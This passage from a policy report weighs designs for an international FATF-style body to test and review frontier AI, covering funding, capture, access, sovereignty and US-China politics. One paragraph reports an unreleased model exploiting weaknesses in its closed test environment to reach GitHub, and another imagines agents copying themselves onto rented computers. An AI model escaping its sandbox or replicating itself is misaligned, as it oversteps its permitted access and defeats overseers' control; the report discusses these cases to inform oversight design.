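Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that sold a bond chose and paid the agency that rated it, so a strict agency risked losing business to a lenient one. The comparison is weaker for a single compulsory tester, since a developer could not switch to another. It applies well to the outside auditors whom the companies' new authority would certify, because if developers could choose their auditor, the most lenient one would get the most work. The authority could prevent this by assigning auditors itself.

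Capture can also hurt competitors. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, a Canadian competitor of the leading American companies, accused them of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis's plan to exempt models below the frontier partly answers this objection, but the founders would still help write the benchmarks that determine which rivals face tests. LawAI reports a related criticism, that central control over frontier AI would entrench already powerful laboratories.

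Public funding removes the direct dependence on developers, but a government could still protect its own national champion inside a FATF-style body. Chesterman and Hall say that companies should be "part of the conversation, but not owners of it", but an agency with no identified source of funding has not yet secured that independence from companies.

### Expertise, access and secrets

Industry money can pay for people and computers that governments struggle to afford. Some members of the companies' working group doubt that the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the resources for increasingly complex tests (李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's report). They had not yet decided whether their authority should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI.

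Experts can only test what a company lets them see. Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A tester who publishes an embarrassing result may not get access to the next model. Nguyen and colleagues would put funding and access in the same multi-year agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

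Access also has to cover models that a company uses only internally. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was running in a test environment closed off from the wider internet. It had received conflicting instructions, one of which was to post its results on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the environment, then used them to reach GitHub. A review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent this.

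*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a 2026 American plan for government-run oversight, would put independent examiners inside AI companies, as the United States does at large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners could spot problems long before a release. But an examiner who spends years in one company may come to share its management's views, so the government would need to rotate examiners among companies.

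Unlike a FINRA examination, a good AI test can produce something dangerous, such as a working cyberattack. A body with early access to every developer's models would also be a very attractive target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing a rating, giving the developer the confidential findings and keeping the most dangerous details classified. This arrangement would be hardest for a global agency, because its members would disagree about who could read the classified details.

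Ho and colleagues offer a partial solution. Testers can develop and run many tests by sending a model questions through an interface, without holding a copy of its weights. Research on a model's internal workings requires the weights, but can often be done on older, less sensitive models. An international body could therefore do much of its work without storing anyone's latest model.

Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the science of testing frontier AI is not settled, and that a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date. They propose certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead. This suits a FATF-style body, which judges how well a system works over time.

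### How quickly each design could start

The industry body could open first because three companies can agree faster than 40 governments, but it would begin with the least authority. Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body judge international standards. They would reserve seats for allied governments from the start.

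A body of governments can write its first rules quickly. FATF published its 40 Recommendations in 1990, the year after it was founded. But LawAI cites critics who note that the IAEA, which opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and got stronger inspection powers only in 1997. An AI agency would need such powers much sooner to be useful.

Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could deal with urgent risks first, but warn that other states may be harder to recruit later if they did not help write the rules. Chesterman and Hall's coalition would face the same problem. A small group could reduce it by promising new members a vote on the next revision of the standard.

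### Making capture harder

Governments can use industry's money without giving industry control over it. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whose plan LawAI reviews, would have companies that create or use generative AI pay unconditionally into a global body that could overrule them. Those companies could still stop paying, so a fee set by law is safer. Congress set up such a fee in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, when it created a private non-profit to inspect audit firms and made listed companies fund it. The SEC appoints the non-profit's board and approves its budget.

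Suppose testing costs $200 million a year and frontier developers together spend $100 billion on computing power. A levy of 0.2% on that spending would cover the cost. A developer that spent $30 billion would owe $60 million whether its last model passed or failed. An international body can't collect taxes, so each government would collect the levy and pay the body a fixed contribution.

Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar AI companies from funding the writing of standards, while letting industry pay for shared testing tools. Governments could afford to fund the writing of standards from general taxation, since it costs far less than testing models.

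**Public appointments.** FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", where supposedly public members acquire conflicts of interest. According to 李, the companies' working group has considered well-known outsiders for senior posts, including former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Outsiders would give the authority more credibility, but they would owe their jobs to the companies. Governments should instead appoint the board of a public AI body for fixed terms and require its members to publish their financial interests every year.

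Limits on staff moving to and from industry are harder to design, because most people who can test frontier models have worked for a developer. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned after about three months. A ban on everyone with industry experience would leave very few candidates. A narrower rule could bar new staff from testing their former employer's models for two years and require them to sell any shares in AI companies. Staff who left would have to wait a year before joining a developer whose models they had tested. Better pay and stable careers, which Nguyen and colleagues recommend, would make these limits easier to accept.

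Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments, which would let safety researchers join an international project without leaving their companies. That could work for research, but nobody should help decide whether their own employer's model passes review.

### A minimum staff and access list

A FATF-style body for AI would need more technical staff than FATF but far fewer than a body that tested every model. If six developers each released a new leading model every four months, there would be 18 a year. At 30 days each, testing them all would take one team 540 days, and because releases bunch together, the work might require three teams. National regulators could do this testing. The international body could repeat the tests on one model in three, which would occupy a single team for 180 days. That team could spend the rest of the year checking whether national regulators can find flaws planted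 in a model.

| Job | Minimum staff | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing models** | 12 | Four people each for cyberattacks, biology and the behaviour of agents |
| **Writing tests** | 6 | New tests every three months, some of them secret |
| **Reviewing countries** | 6 | Five reviews a year, with assessors on loan from governments |
| **Helping national regulators** | 4 | Training and advice after a poor review |
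| **Receiving incident reports** | 5 | One person on duty for all 168 hours of the week, at 35 hours each |
| **Security** | 6 | Protecting test results and vetting staff |
| **Law and administration** | 6 | Includes support for an independent appeals panel |
| **Total** | **45** | |

These are rough estimates, and a faster release schedule would raise them. The staff would also need access to:

- every new frontier model for at least 30 days before release, including a version without safeguards, which shows what a thief could do with it
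- models that developers use only internally, from the day employees start giving them real work
- enough computing power for large tests, under the body's own control
- the internal workings of selected models, on the developer's premises
- national regulators' test results and incident files, and private interviews with their staff
- released models again after a major update or the addition of powerful new tools

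The body would have no authority of its own to demand this access from a company. Each member government would have to make the access a legal condition of selling frontier models, and keep that law in force after a bad result. The body should also pick at random which models to retest, because a national regulator allowed to choose would offer the ones it had tested best.

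## Sovereignty, and whether the United States and China could be bound

A government that gives foreign assessors access to its companies' models can revoke that access by changing its own law, so a FATF-style body for AI would work only as long as its most important members wanted it to. Governments also have three reasons to be wary of joining. Countries without a seat would have to follow rules that others wrote. Penalties would hurt weak countries most, even though the United States and China have most of the frontier AI. And no government wants foreigners to learn how its military and intelligence agencies use the technology.

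### Consent

FATF has 38 member jurisdictions but applies its standards to more than 200. FATF (2026) lists only one African member, South Africa, yet African countries have at times made up more than half of the grey list. Other African countries may have to pass laws, under threat of grey-listing, to meet standards they had no vote on.

FATF gives non-members a role through nine regional bodies. Countries outside FATF review one another through groups such as the Eastern and Southern Africa Anti-Money Laundering Group, and their delegates attend FATF's plenary meetings. Regional bodies also help review powerful countries. FATF conducted its 2026 evaluation of the United States jointly with its Asia/Pacific and Caribbean counterparts. The FSB gives outsiders a smaller role. It consults about 70 non-member jurisdictions through six regional groups, according to the Financial Stability Board's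 *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). In both organisations, outsiders can object that a rule suits major financial centres better than developing countries, but the members decide whether to change it.

With AI, the more countries the rules covered, the more would have a grievance. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compare proposals to regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴. The Biden administration's threshold for reporting was 10²⁶, which is 100,000 times the lowest of these. A rule set that low would cover universities and small companies in dozens of countries, and all those countries would want a say in it. A threshold of 10²⁶ would cover a handful of developers,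 most of them American or Chinese, and other countries would have to do little beyond checking the customers of their data centres.

But governments outside the leading group want more than an exemption. The organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions before the event. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. At a summit in Barbados that November, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of the chips that run AI models, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*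 (2026).

These governments would have little reason to join a body that offered them only safety rules. It could also offer training for their regulators, time on its computers for testing, and a vote on each revision of the standard, all without having to supply the models it judges.

### How FATF treats powerful members

A FATF listing works because foreign banks can do without the listed country's business. Few international banks could stop dealing in dollars, so if FATF listed the United States, banks that acted on the listing would suffer too. The imbalance in AI may be greater. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN's scientific panel on AI, which found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

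FATF's dealings with the United States over anonymous companies are the best available test of whether peer review can move such a country.

| Year | Who had to tell the US government about a company's owners | FATF's rating of the law (Recommendation 24) | FATF's rating of the results (Immediate Outcome 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Almost nobody | Non-compliant | Low |
| 2024 | Many American and foreign companies | Largely compliant | Not reassessed |
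| 2026 | Foreign companies only | Partially compliant | Low |

FATF's *United States* page says the 2016 assessment found a robust regime with serious gaps in access to ownership information. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and companies began reporting their owners in January 2024. That March, FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the rating of the law by two grades. Compliance Week's *U.S. BOI efforts earn it upgraded rating from FATF* says the United States had failed on the subject in seven consecutive assessments before the upgrade.

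The success lasted a year, until the Treasury exempted domestic companies and American owners in March 2025, according to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026). In August 2026 the Treasury made the exemption permanent, even though FATF's president had called shell companies the "getaway car" for criminals and promised that the new evaluations would concentrate on them (BNN Bloomberg, *Financial crime watchdog calls for countries to come clean on shell companies*, 2025). By August, domestic companies had filed about 15 million reports, and the Treasury planned to delete the information about Americans in them, according to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026).

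FATF published its new evaluation on 1 December 2026. It estimated that the surviving rule would cover 11,667 foreign companies a year, compared with 32 million under the original plan. FATF also gave the United States a low rating for supervision outside the financial sector, because American lawyers, accountants and estate agents still have no comprehensive duties to guard against money laundering. The United States now has three years to complete a list of actions, including ending the exemption for American owners, and must report to FATF more often than a country with better ratings. The Treasury had announced the result in November under a headline about FATF recognising the effectiveness of the American system.

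That headline was selective but had some basis. The United States scored high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes and was at least largely compliant with 30 of the 40 Recommendations. Its weak ratings on the other two outcomes and ten Recommendations were too few to trigger a special review, so FATF could keep the United States off the grey list under its ordinary rules. But those rules let a country with good police and prosecutors neglect one important duty for decades. An AI body that combined ratings the same way could pass a country that has excellent laws on security and incident reporting but lets its developers release untested models. For a few duties, such as testing before release, the body should not let good ratings elsewhere make up for a failure.

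FATF has treated China similarly. Its 2019 evaluation gave China low ratings on the same two outcomes, and on financial sanctions against terrorists and weapons proliferators. FATF then monitored China more closely but never listed it. China rewrote its anti-money-laundering law, effective January 2025, before the assessors were due to return. The prospect of another review probably encouraged the change, though Beijing also has its own reasons to watch money leaving the country.

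Russia is the only powerful member FATF has punished. On 24 February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FATF suspended its membership, the first time it had suspended any country. FATF (2023) strongly condemned the war. Orrick's *FATF suspends Russia's task force membership* (2023) notes that Russia must still apply the standards and pay its dues. A year later, FATF (2024) warned about ransomware and about Russia's growing financial ties with countries under countermeasures, but asked other governments only to remain vigilant. Russia lost its voice in FATF, but the suspension placed no new restriction on its banks.

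Russia's suspension from FATF could make China more reluctant to join an AI body. FATF's members cited the war in Ukraine rather than Russia's money-laundering controls. A Chinese government that foresaw a crisis over Taiwan might not want its companies' foreign sales to depend on a body that could suspend China in response.

### What the United States and China might both want

If neither country fears a penalty, each will keep to a standard only if it expects to gain from doing so. Criminals who use AI to attack banks or build a biological weapon threaten both countries, and each would lose less by complying if the other accepted the same limits. This shared interest is stronger for some rules than for others.

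Warnings about incidents are the easiest case. If an American laboratory discovers that its agents can copy themselves onto rented computers, Chinese cloud companies can block the same method once they hear of it. The warning would cause the United States some embarrassment and perhaps reveal a little about its methods. Customer checks are nearly as easy, because neither government gains much from letting an unidentified customer rent 20,000 chips.

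The security of model weights is harder. Each government would like the other's models to be safe from criminals, but its own intelligence service may want to steal them. Inspectors who know how a laboratory protects its weights also know where that protection is weak. The two countries could agree on a level of security without exchanging the details, but each would then have to trust the other to meet it.

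A limit on training more powerful models would be hardest of all because it would reward cheating the most. A country that secretly kept training them would pull ahead of one that stopped. The limit would need verification of the kind used in arms control, with access to data centres, and a review every six years would be far too slow. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could order a developer to pause if the risks were unacceptable. This power would go much further than anything FATF can do, and both governments would have to accept a foreign veto over an industry they consider strategic.

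The shared-interest reply is therefore a convincing argument for a modest standard aimed at misuse by third parties, but a weak one for the limits sought by people most worried about loss of control.

### Military and intelligence uses

Trager and colleagues deal with the security objection by leaving military AI out of their plan. Nuclear inspection already works with a large gap of this kind. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers let the IAEA inspect only the civil facilities they have offered. This arrangement has lasted for decades, but it does not limit their arsenals.

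Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI because one model can serve both. Suppose a developer sells a model to hospitals and supplies the army with a version that refuses fewer requests. Civilian assessors would test only the hospitals' version, but a report that it can break into a well-defended network would also reveal roughly what the army's version can do. A government could also use the military exemption to escape the rules altogether by declaring a commercial laboratory's training run a defence project.

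Much of American policy on frontier models is already secret. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a classified process for deciding which models it covers. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order rules out compulsory licences or clearance. According to Tanner and colleagues, it puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge and gives the civilian standards institute only a consultative role. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* reports that the White House has no plans to publish the framework for these reviews. A foreign assessor could confirm that the reviews take place but could not judge their quality.

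Developers have their own reason to avoid a standard that covers military work. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. An American developer that accepted an international restriction on military use might have to give up either its certificate or its government customers.

The most practical boundary is the public release of a model. Any model that a company sells or publishes would have to pass the tests, even if the armed forces also used it, while models that only the armed forces could use would be exempt. Assessors would then cover most of the models that criminals can easily get. They would miss weapons that leak, like the National Security Agency hacking tool used in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. They would also miss a developer's unreleased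 models if the government took them over for its own use, and those may be the most capable models in the country.

### The G7 lunch

The governments and companies pressing for international AI standards in 2026 disagreed about which countries to include. At the G7 lunch in Évian on 17 June, Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane afterwards describing the idea as a forum in which "different democratic countries" might work out safety standards. He added that the standards could help those countries keep access to frontier models.

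Reports differ on what the executives wanted to do about China. The Next Web says Amodei's list of areas for cooperation included trade in chips and critical components that excluded China. Quartz (2026) describes coordinated limits on chip exports to China. PYMNTS says the coalition itself would exclude China, which would make it "a kind of NATO for AI". These accounts rely on unnamed people with knowledge of a private meeting. The difference matters because a government can refuse to sell China chips and still negotiate with it about safety, but a body that bars China from membership can't review Chinese regulators.

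The atmosphere in the room was competitive. POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that China came up several times, according to one participant's notes. Victor Riparbelli, head of the British AI company Synthesia, told POLITICO that the G7 and its allies had to win the race against autocratic countries. Trump said afterwards that everyone had to be careful with AI and that the United States was leading China.

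Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to The Next Web. An OpenAI official said Carney had also compared the proposed forum to the FSB, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018 (Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026)). The comparison doesn't fit a coalition of democracies well, because China belongs to the FSB. Carney may have been thinking mainly of how the FSB works without legal force.

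The lunch produced no commitments on frontier standards. MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) reports that the leaders' formal statement asked financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information. The G7 thus agreed to help banks protect themselves but set no requirements for AI developers.

### Wider initiatives

Finland and Norway tried a more open approach in September with a short statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Finnish president's office. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes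 certain levels of capability.

The first list of signatories, dated 21 September, had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. It included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but nobody from the United States or China. The statement remained open for signature, and the number of countries later passed 30. The proposed institution would resemble FATF in setting standards and checking compliance, but the statement does not mention penalties. This omission made the statement easier to sign, but countries could also more easily ignore the resulting body.

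At the close of the Barbados summit on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI's risks, with independent and credible oversight. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. UN members have so far authorised only one more session of the organisation's own forum, the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

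Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 offers the next opening. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that nations must agree to keep AI under human control. He will use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The independent checks could be the start of a review system if governments agree on who does them. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain would be asking other countries to accept checks that it has not yet put into its own law.

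### American and Chinese policy

The American government has built coalitions of its own, but mostly for trade and growth. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of its June 2026 summit, where the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Two weeks later, at the UN's meeting in Geneva, a White House adviser spoke for the United States about adoption and economic growth.

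China supports a wider membership and proposes to host the organisation. Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping took up the idea later that year. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a place to cooperate on innovation. A separate Chinese action plan lists security governance as one of eight areas of cooperation, alongside computing and open ecosystems. The organisation would respond to many poorer governments' demand for access to AI, but nothing in these descriptions suggests that foreign assessors would examine China's own regulators.

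Many governments are keeping several options open. Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan all joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Finnish-Norwegian statement in September. For the biggest powers, joining a body that another power leads could look like a defeat, whatever its rules. Some technical cooperation might avoid this problem. In July, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. If American and Chinese institutes adopted some of the same tests, each side could compare results without joining the other's organisation.

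### Which countries should begin

| | Allies first | United States and China first | G20 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers** | At least 75% with the United States, at most 10% without it | About 90% | At least 90% |
| **Closest precedent** | FATF in 1989 | Cold War arms control | FSB in 2009 |
| **Main advantage** | Members already share sensitive information | It covers the two countries with most frontier AI | Both powers take part, along with large developing countries |
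| **Main loss** | China's participation | Other countries' consent, and neutral assessors | Speed and strict rules |

**Starting with allies** is the quickest route, because governments that already share intelligence can more easily share test results. It also follows FATF's history, which Shankar recommends as a model for AI. But FATF was founded in 1989, and China joined only in 2007. AI changes too fast for an 18-year wait, and the wait could be longer if the founders began by treating China as the opponent. Carney seems aware of the limits of a small group. Days before the lunch, he said that the G7 no longer runs the world, according to the Canadian Press headline *Carney says G7 no longer runs the world or pretends to* (2026).

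**Starting with the United States and China** would cover the countries that matter most, and Wagman considers an understanding between them essential. But FATF's method depends on having many members. When assessors from five countries criticise a sixth, its government can't easily dismiss them all as rivals. With only two members, every bad review would look like an attack by a rival, and no third country could settle the argument. Other countries would have to accept rules the two had designed to suit themselves. An agreement between two governments can also collapse suddenly if one of them changes its mind.

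Starting with the G20 would include the United States and China along with India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union, and would answer the consent objection better than the alternatives. But the members, including Russia, would have to reach consensus, and many seem not to want strict rules. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a G20 meeting of commerce and technology ministers in North Carolina that the worst outcome would be to miss out on AI. Axios reported that many of the ministers nodded. A G20 standard would therefore probably consist of principles that each government already believed it was following.

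Combining these routes would sacrifice less than following any one of them. Allies could begin the reviews, since they are the most likely to let assessors see anything useful. They could publish their standard and most of their tests, and admit any country that passed, including China. It would be better to keep chip controls in a separate agreement, so that Chinese regulators could join the safety work without first winning a trade dispute. Meanwhile, the United States and China could agree to warn each other about serious incidents, which requires no assessors and little trust. The G20 could adopt the standard once a few reviews had shown that it worked.

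The plan still depends on the United States. Without it, the allies would have at most a tenth of the computing power in the largest systems and no authority over the leading developers. If the United States joined, they would be reviewing a government that has not published its framework for examining frontier models and has promised not to make it compulsory. Congress would have to change that before assessors from any country had much of an American system to review.
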